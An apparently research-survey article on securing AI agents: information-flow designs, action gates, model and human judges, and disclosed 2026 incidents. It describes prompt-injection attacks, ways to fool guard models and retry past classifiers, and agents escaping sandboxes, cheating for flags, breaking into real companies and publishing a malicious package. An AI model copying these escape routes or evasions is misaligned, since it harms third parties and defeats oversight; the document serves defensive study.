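Randori completed more tasks because its planner can endorse untrusted data, declaring in advance that a particular value may be used in a sensitive action. Without endorsement, an agent can't read a bill and pay it. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited a task of this kind by replacing the file the agent was asked to follow with a request for a different payment. Label checks can't prevent this, because the user told the agent to follow the file and the labels don't show whether its contents are genuine. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the checks blocked this attack, but MiMo-v2.5 completed 26 runs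 instead of 31.

### Choosing actions along the way

CaMeL has to write its plan before it reads any data, which is awkward for tasks such as completing everything on a to-do list, where the right actions depend on the list's contents. Costa and colleagues found that such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

The FIDES system lets the model choose actions one at a time. When a tool returns untrusted content, the harness hides it in a variable that the model can pass to other tools without seeing its contents. If the model opens the variable, the harness marks the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks sensitive actions from then on.

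FIDES also offers a compromise. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the calendar event if there is one. The agent can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, and read only that answer. A planted instruction might change the answer, but one bit is too small to hold a new command. If the answer is yes, the agent has the quarantined model extract the meeting details and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them.

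With GPT-4o and no attacks, the completion rates were:

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

No attack truly succeeded against either agent with the checks on, but 21 succeeded against FIDES with them off, about as many as when GPT-4o only discarded unneeded tools. FIDES therefore depends on its label checks much more than CaMeL does, because its model can open untrusted content and continue working.

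*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to secure agents. Real products often make the ordinary agent stop for human approval before sensitive actions, and the benchmark ignores those interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues counted the tasks that each agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and Prudentia, their own successor to FIDES, 59.1%.

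Prudentia improves on FIDES mainly by telling the model what the policies are, so that the model can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, so if an email lists ten chores, the user approves the email instead of ten separate actions. With o4-mini, this reduced approvals on completed tasks from 36.8 to 19.2 across the benchmark, while the completion rate fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. The benefit depends on users reading what they approve, because a user who endorses an email without reading it also approves any instructions planted in it.

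The argument is persuasive for deployers who would otherwise require approval at every step, but limits do reduce the number of tasks completed for those who run agents without approvals.

### Several agents, and agents that use a screen

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents delegate work to each other, even if every agent runs CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent got details of job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Planted text in the database never reached the planning models of the first two agents. But the coordinating agent put the summary, which contained the planted text, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and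 also emailed it to an outside address. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the notification agent acted on planted text that arrived in a trusted request.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering the instruction channel. Across five models, with 949 attacked runs per model and all policies switched off, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

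The rates behind the first average varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL may still add protection for the stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may only reflect this benchmark's attacks, and the results of adaptive attacks on other models support their warning.

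On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. This kind of security therefore seems to reduce task completion less as models get better at writing plans.

Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a screen, because it can't know which windows will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes many branches in advance, so that an unexpected screen leads to a recovery step instead of a failure. On 60 tasks, three models solved 65.0% to 68.3% when allowed five attempts at each. More branches also give an attacker more paths to choose from. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences,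 because writing a whole program takes longer than choosing the next tool call.

### Agents designed for a narrower job

FIDES tries to keep a general-purpose agent and track what it has read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more pessimistic. They consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models, and advise developers to build agents that can do less. Under their rule, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs:

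| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
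| Dual model | The planner handles outside content only through variable names | Change the value of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply through retrieved data |

The right design depends on the product. A customer service bot that only links to orders and settings pages can use an action selector and lose very little. Map-reduce is a better fit for searching files for this month's invoices. Instructions in a malicious file can cause it to be marked as an invoice, but they can't make the agent email other files to the attacker. None of these designs neatly fits an assistant for someone's whole working life. CaMeL comes closest, with the drawbacks described above.

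### Five boundaries and the research around them

Two surveys from July 2026 tried to organize this research. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by the boundary where isolation first breaks. The five boundaries are between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, the agent's decisions and their execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment.

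The classification is useful because a failure often starts at one boundary and causes harm at another. In the job applicant example, the text entered through a tool, passed between agents, and did harm when an email went out. A sandbox that covered only files would not have stopped any of this. Running CaMeL on each agent protected the boundary between tool and agent but not the one between agents.

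Rashidi reviewed 39 papers in 17 categories and found that researchers rarely cite work outside their own category. Researchers almost never compare sandboxes with permission systems on a shared benchmark, so a deployer with a limited budget has little evidence about which to build first. Isolation researchers do not retest their defences against the kind of search that broke most of the denylists. Researchers studying agents that act on outdated checks often describe the same problem as those studying attacks through tool protocols, but in different words.

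Rashidi identifies two more gaps. First, every enforcement mechanism in the review depends on the policy author being honest, and none deals with mistakes in the policy. Second, none of the access-control papers addresses overreach without an attacker, even though the review includes the measurements by Qu and colleagues.

### Harm within the permissions, and the problem of scope

The neglect of overreach matters because data-flow designs mainly detect outside influence. The PocketOS deletion involved no attacker, so a label check would probably not have flagged it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model that misunderstands its task. For example, an agent with permission to pay invoices could still pay the wrong one.

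Narrower permissions would reduce this harm, but someone has to decide how narrow to make them. That is fairly easy for a bot that answers questions about orders. It is harder when a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build, because the developer can't list in advance every file, package and website the agent will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and the developer will be tempted to widen them until they protect very little.

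If the model sets its own scope, safety again depends partly on its compliance. Randori's planner chooses its endorsements before it reads any outside data, so an attacker can't influence them directly. But Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops the planner from endorsing too freely. Prudentia asks the user instead, so its protection depends on how closely the user pays attention. TACIT relies on people to review each agent's environment beforehand. Its reusable code is about 1,000 lines, and each new field of work takes a few hundred more. That is a reasonable amount of work for a bank but a lot for someone who wants help tidying an inbox.

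### Errors in the enforcing software

A structural limit also depends on the software that enforces it. Garby and colleagues found several flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. In some conditional code, it failed to update a label, so a value marked public could reveal a secret. When it inserted untrusted text into a longer string, the result counted as trusted. The label tracking also fell short of complete mediation because it did not cover the loop that retries a failed program. An attacker could have recovered a secret one bit at a time by repeating runs. Rashidi also confirmed four published vulnerabilities in software that agents depend on, two of them in Claude Code.

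Garby and colleagues responded by writing an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that it tracks labels correctly, even for programs that a model writes during the run. The proofs rule out flaws like those in CaMeL's interpreter. The protection still depends on a developer labelling each source of data correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool. If someone marks a public web page as trusted, the interpreter will treat its contents as trusted.

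## Checking each action before it runs

Permissions settle whether an agent can pay invoices at all, while an action gate checks each payment. Before the harness runs a tool call, it passes the call to the gate, which compares it with a rule and with the current state, such as how much the agent has already sent today. The gate then returns one of four decisions:

$$g(\text{call}, \text{history}, \text{state}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{change}, \text{block}, \text{escalate}\}$$

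Suppose a company caps transfers at 500 dollars a day, and an agent that has already sent 300 proposes to send 300 more. The gate could block the transfer, cut it to 200 dollars, or hold it until a manager approves. A gate that blocks a call usually returns a reason, so the agent can try something else.

Gates that change actions are less common. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) describes one for plans that language models drafted in response to 200 real security incidents in the financial sector. The gate inserts required steps that are missing and removes actions that lack a required approval. It removed 466 unapproved actions, and the plans still covered as much of what human analysts had done in the same cases as they had before. No real incident triggered the rules for inserting steps. When the researchers put the same policy text in each model's prompt, Claude Sonnet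 4.6 broke the rules much more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often.

The judge inside a gate can be fixed code, another model or a person.

### Turning a written policy into code

Most company policies are written in prose, so someone has to translate them into rules before code can enforce them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of this work. A program splits the policy into clauses, and a language model makes five attempts at turning each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed list. Ordinary code then checks every candidate, keeps those that appear in at least three attempts, and writes the final rules. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever the booking is in basic economy.

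When the researchers removed all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The checks had repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline policy and 13% of those for the retail policy. One candidate required the user to log in before the agent could use any tool, including the two tools that log users in, so no conversation could have started. Another required the user's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

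A rule can also run without error but enforce the wrong policy. A telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers found the mistake by replaying old conversations through the gate, which refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the conversations that had succeeded.

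Once the rules are in place, the gate runs without a model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get a call through by claiming that the user approved it. Each confirmation covers only one change.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks in simulated customer service. The agent, an open model called Gemma 4 26B, attempted each task several times. Separate hand-written rules determined which of its writes (calls that change data) broke the policy. The last column below is the total minus the violations.

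| Set-up | Writes carried out | Violations | Violation rate | Writes within policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 119 |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 113 |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 423 |
| Retail, with gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 542 |

The violation rate fell 26-fold for the airline and 4.5-fold for the shop. The airline gate refused 226 attempts, and the agent carried out only a third as many writes with it. Because a gate could also lower the violation rate by refusing almost everything, the number of writes within policy matters too. That number hardly changed (119 without the gate and 113 with it), so most of the lost writes were ones that broke the airline's policy. The agent also completed more airline tasks, and its chance of succeeding on four attempts in a row rose from 21.2% to 34.4%. Its success on retail tasks did not change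 significantly.

The size of the improvement depends more on how one reads the policy's confirmation rule. The scoring required a separate yes for every write. If one yes can cover several changes the agent announced together, the violation rates without the gate drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the improvements shrink to 14-fold and 2.6-fold.

The gate also enforces only the rules that the compiler extracted. The compiler extracted none from two of the eight airline sections and four of the twelve retail sections. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiler never turned into rules. The gate also refused some cabin upgrades that the airline's policy allows for basic economy passengers.

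In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a gate compiled from a policy the researchers wrote themselves cut the success rate of attacks using planted instructions from 46.5% to zero. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allowed. On one of the other AgentDojo suites, the gate reduced ordinary task completion by as much as 76 percentage points, because many legitimate tasks there require the agent to act on a name or address it has just read, and the gate can't distinguish that from an attack.

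### When blocking an action helps the task

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four gates by hand for the same airline benchmark. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%).

Blocking an agent's forbidden actions makes it more successful because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures without gates, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. When a gate refuses an action, the agent sees the refusal and can sometimes recover. In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The gated agents handled it correctly in all 16 attempts because the gate used the booking record, not the user's claims. Agents without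 gates handled it correctly at most once in 16 attempts.

A gate written in fixed code applies its rule the same way every time, even if the rule is wrong. In an audit, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. However, removing it from a five-gate version lowered success by only two points, so that attribution is less well supported than the overall result. Removing any of the other gates raised success by three to six points.

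The gates made no clear difference on retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. A gate helps most when the tools enforce few of the rules themselves. This would explain why *NOMOS* did find a large improvement on retail tasks. In that paper, 84% of the gate's retail blocks were for missing confirmations, a rule that the tools evidently did not enforce.

The harness is designed to let a call through if a gate crashes. That is sensible in a study of task success, but a gate that guards against attackers should block calls when it fails.

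### Rules that a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate of fixed code can enforce without ever blocking an agent that is complying. Let *P* be the set of all action sequences a rule permits. The first condition is that every forbidden sequence *x* must go wrong at some definite step *n*, after which no continuation *y* can put it right:

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\; \forall y:\; x_{\le n}\,y \notin P$$

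The second condition is that the gate must be able to recognise that step from the facts it has.

A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions. The gate keeps a running total for the day and blocks a transfer of *v* if the total plus *v* would exceed the cap. The violation happens at a single step, and the gate has all the numbers required to detect it.

Under the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", a payment without a confirmation isn't yet a violation, because the confirmation could still come. If the gate allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, it can't reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it may be stopping an agent that was about to confirm. A deployer could instead forbid a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. A gate can enforce this different rule, but the last payment might still go unconfirmed.

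Some rules can be enforced only by checking earlier actions as well as the current one. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that one tool's output must be validated before another tool uses it. When an agent breaks this rule, each call looks fine by itself, but the validation step between them is missing. The paper's gate checks each new call against the whole history of the run. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

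The second condition excludes many of the rules people write. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Of these, 17% concern only the agent's reasoning or style, 38% depend on the contents of files, 29% can be checked from a single event such as one command, and 16% depend on a sequence of events. About three-quarters of the rules that software could observe do not name the commands or files involved. For example, a gate cannot enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone specifies the command that runs the tests.

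Existing products cover even less. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in Claude Code's instruction files with the controls built into the software. An automated classifier estimated that those controls could express 16.6% of the rules, and human labelling suggested that the estimate was too high. "Never commit secrets" is a typical rule that the controls can't express, because it concerns what is in a file, while the permission rules check commands, paths and domains.

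### Effects that the tool call does not show

A check at the tool call can examine a request such as "run this script", but may not cover what the script does. Code in the operating system can check more, because every program has to go through the operating system to open a file or contact a network.

ActPlane puts its checks there. Zheng and colleagues compared it with three gates at the tool call, using 38 rules from their collection and 190 recorded coding sessions. In some sessions, the agent broke the rule with a direct command, while in others it did so through a script or a command that looked harmless. They counted a result as correct if the agent corrected a violation after the gate intervened, or if it completed permitted work without wrongful interference.

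| System | Where it checks | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each call | Tool call | 48.4% |
| Fixed text patterns | Tool call | 45.3% |
| Information-flow labels (FIDES) | Tool call | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | Operating system | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | Operating system | 75.8% |

The four systems that lacked at least one of the two features did about equally badly, for different reasons. The gates at the tool call did well enough on direct violations but scored close to zero on hidden ones. ActPlane without explanations detected 75.4% of violations, nearly as many as the full version (77.2%), but the agent complied after only 31.4% of those detections. With the full version, whose refusals explained which rule applied and what to do, the agent complied after 97.7% of detections.

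Explanations also led to more wrongful interference. The full version wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, compared with one for the version without explanations, probably because agents also obey mistaken refusals that sound reasonable. Most of the mistakes came from rules that a model had translated too broadly. ActPlane slowed the computer by 1.9% to 8.4%, a small delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

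Another solution is to run the command and look at the result before deciding whether to allow it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. Each project defines the command for itself, so in one project it deletes only those files and in another it deletes the source code and its history, and nobody can tell which it will do from the command's text.

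A system called Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command, and gives a second model a short report of what changed. If that model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, the harness restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. When harm was hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six other systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a broader benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with the other systems.

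Caper works because files can be restored, and its tests ran with the network switched off. It can report that a program tried to contact a server, but it can't recall an email after letting it go out and inspecting the consequences.

### Another model as the judge

Rules such as "do nothing the user would object to" need judgement, which is the main reason to have a model check each action. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

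Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run. Read-only actions and edits inside the project skip the classifier. Everything else goes to a fast first stage that outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it and can reverse the decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't use it to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool outputs, where planted instructions would appear.

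The measured error rates vary enormously with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff sessions: 52 real overreaching actions, 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a user study | 11% | |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% | |
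| Ambiguous requests in an independent stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first row is closest to ordinary use, but its 17% represents nine of 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

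The last row comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises a test of this kind of vagueness. The test used 128 scenarios, such as cancelling a job or clearing out old branches, with varying detail about what the user meant. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it, and some never reached it. The 81% figure doesn't represent everyday use, but it suggests that auto mode protects least when a user gives a loose instruction to an agent with a lot of power. The branch deletions in Anthropic's own incident log began this way.

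A model judge usually can't reduce its misses without raising more false alarms, or the reverse. Auto mode's first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Ray shows that, for a single decision with fixed information, no combination of judges can improve this trade-off beyond a certain limit. In one of his experiments, a small model used as a gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

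Better information can make a model's checks more reliable, as Caper's reports of real effects did. Training can too, although the guard that Shang and colleagues trained still let through about 8% of violations. A model also takes longer to run than code. Yu and colleagues compared their gate with a model that read the whole conversation before each write. Task success did not differ significantly, but the simulations with the model took 74% longer. When a smaller model did the checking, task success was significantly worse.

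Classifiers seem to help against prompt injection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when Codex ran with full access and in 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. None of the 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but this is weak evidence that the classifier helped, since only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off.

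### Judges that respond to the wrong cue

Attackers can also try to fool the judge. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that label chatbot answers as harmful or harmless. The researchers added a sentence of refusal to harmful answers, which remained just as harmful. At least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of one guard model, WildGuard, from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of harmful answers, compared with 0.7% for unrelated sentences.

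The training data is the likely cause. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard's training data are labelled harmless, so the guard could score well by treating anything that sounds like a refusal as safe. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers were much less affected, at about 5%. Feng and colleagues also found a small set of components in the guards that were responsible for this shortcut. Suppressing them cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%.

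These guards judged chat answers, so the percentages may not be the same for tool calls. The weakness would still matter for tool calls because an agent sometimes refuses in words while making the forbidden call, and a judge that read both could wrongly approve the call because of the refusal. Auto mode's classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't receive the agent's words. Other cues can still mislead a judge. When Ray inserted one short phrase into the text that judges read, without changing the underlying request, 8 of 11 judges missed 20 to 60 percentage points more of the violations.

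### A person as the judge

The traditional way to check an action is to ask the user for permission. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, so they are willing to refuse when there is something worth reading.

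Anthropic tested how carefully people check permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode missed, so having a person check whatever auto mode allowed would have added almost no protection.

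Anthropic stands to benefit from this result. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, the collection that Rashidi cites, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the user could not tell from the prompt what would happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns vendors not to read repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may reflect habit or delivery pressure.

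People do better with fewer prompts, but they still don't do well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* studied 113 people with no software background. Some approved every action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote standing rules in advance. The rule-writers did worst, with about 60% of the overreaching actions going ahead under their rules. The implied figures are about 40% for the people who approved each action and 46% for the model's review.

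The rules failed because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Many people seem to prefer deciding later, but they are busy when the request comes.

### Whose compliance each judge needs

A gate written in fixed code works without the agent's cooperation, provided that every route to the action passes through the gate and the agent can't alter the rules or the facts they rely on. In ActPlane, rules loaded before the agent starts hold whatever the agent does, but agents can also write rules for themselves, and those help only if the agent is trying to behave. Even when the agent can't interfere, a coded gate still depends on people to write the policy and translate it into code correctly.

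When a model judges each action, the agent's compliance still matters somewhat, because a blocked agent can try again. Auto mode tells the agent not to work around a refusal, and stops it after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A cooperative agent takes the first refusal as final. An uncooperative agent that tried an overreaching action three times, with an independent 17% chance of approval each time, would succeed about 43% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because a judge that has blocked an action once is likely to recognise it again. Retrying can still get an action past a judge that makes mistakes, but not past a correct rule in code. The judge's own training matters more than the agent's compliance or the limits on blocks, and a deployer who uses the same model as agent and judge should expect both to miss some of the same problems.

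When a person judges each action, the check depends on that person's attention. It also depends on the agent if the agent writes the description that the person reads. Asking the user for approval does not protect against misuse, because the user is the one who wants the harm.

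## What happened when the boundary itself failed

A sandbox with no gaps still protects when the agent inside it stops cooperating. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been offline, and had then broken into other organisations' systems. The tests measured hacking ability, so both companies had deliberately switched off several other safeguards. After the boundary failed, the outcome depended mostly on the models' trained dispositions.

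### The OpenAI models that left their sandbox

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident on July 21. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers, on models it had made less likely to refuse hacking requests. The sandbox had no direct internet connection and could reach only an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

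OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows that the boundary had failed weeks earlier. In late May, agents in training runs were already getting online through the package service and leaving each other messages there. An internal team noticed some of this, but the people who handled an outage of the service in July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the service by July 8, and agents were online through it again the same day.

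Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage. Its agents seem to have searched outside the test environment mainly when they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they continued because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

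Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. Another paused because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face, then went ahead when a fellow agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Training agents to consider where an instruction comes from should prevent this mistake, but that training has mostly focused on hostile web pages and emails, and these agents were reading messages from copies of themselves.

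OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate of attempts more than 100-fold. That is a large effect for safeguards that partly depend on the model's compliance, although the test does not separate the effects of the two. It might still not have been enough, because even a rare failure becomes likely over enough runs, and in July the agents shared the routes they found, so one agent's success could help the others.

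OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had seen warning signs in May without recognising their importance.

### Four cases at Anthropic

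OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first results on July 30. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident. By then, the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

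The same outside partner had built all four exercises, each of which asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions did not say which systems were in scope or limit where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic told Claude each time that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the environment's configuration had left it online, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's models, did not have to break out of a sealed sandbox.

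Each time, Anthropic had switched off the cyber classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released models, but the models still had their safety training.

| Model | Why it went looking elsewhere | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's information | It used up its token budget |
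| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the target | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach the target through a public software registry | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
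| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated. It spent hundreds of steps looking for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number so that it could register an account. It published the package, and the registry removed it within an hour.

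The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. The model tried seven more times during the run. A working exit might have prevented that incident.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, and noted that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now also faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue and for being willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

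### Changing the evidence

To find out what would have stopped the models, Anthropic chose points in the transcripts, edited what the models had just read, and reran them from there. A second model simulated the results of the actions they took next.

Evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, such evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without the evidence. When researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

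Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system when it had no task to finish. Separate copies of the model, shown each tool result without the rest of the run, classified 79% of the results as such evidence. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps.

Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission rather than evidence about realism:

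| Text added before Opus 4.7's next steps | Replays in which it acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all limited to reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

This makes sense for a model that already believed the company was real. The model answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but it admitted every time that nobody had granted it when asked who had.

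Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model immediately stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn after the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The reminder was still in the context and only a few steps old, but the model's own recent actions had begun to outweigh it. Anthropic observed the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

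These reminders came after the model had started down the wrong path. A clear rule at the start might have prevented that, and Anthropic thinks it probably would have. But the Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 steps, so a deployer who relies on a written boundary should probably repeat it during the run.

The internal research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it had looked in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would have stopped within 100 steps about 43% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, and a model that had explained away the evidence once could have continued indefinitely.

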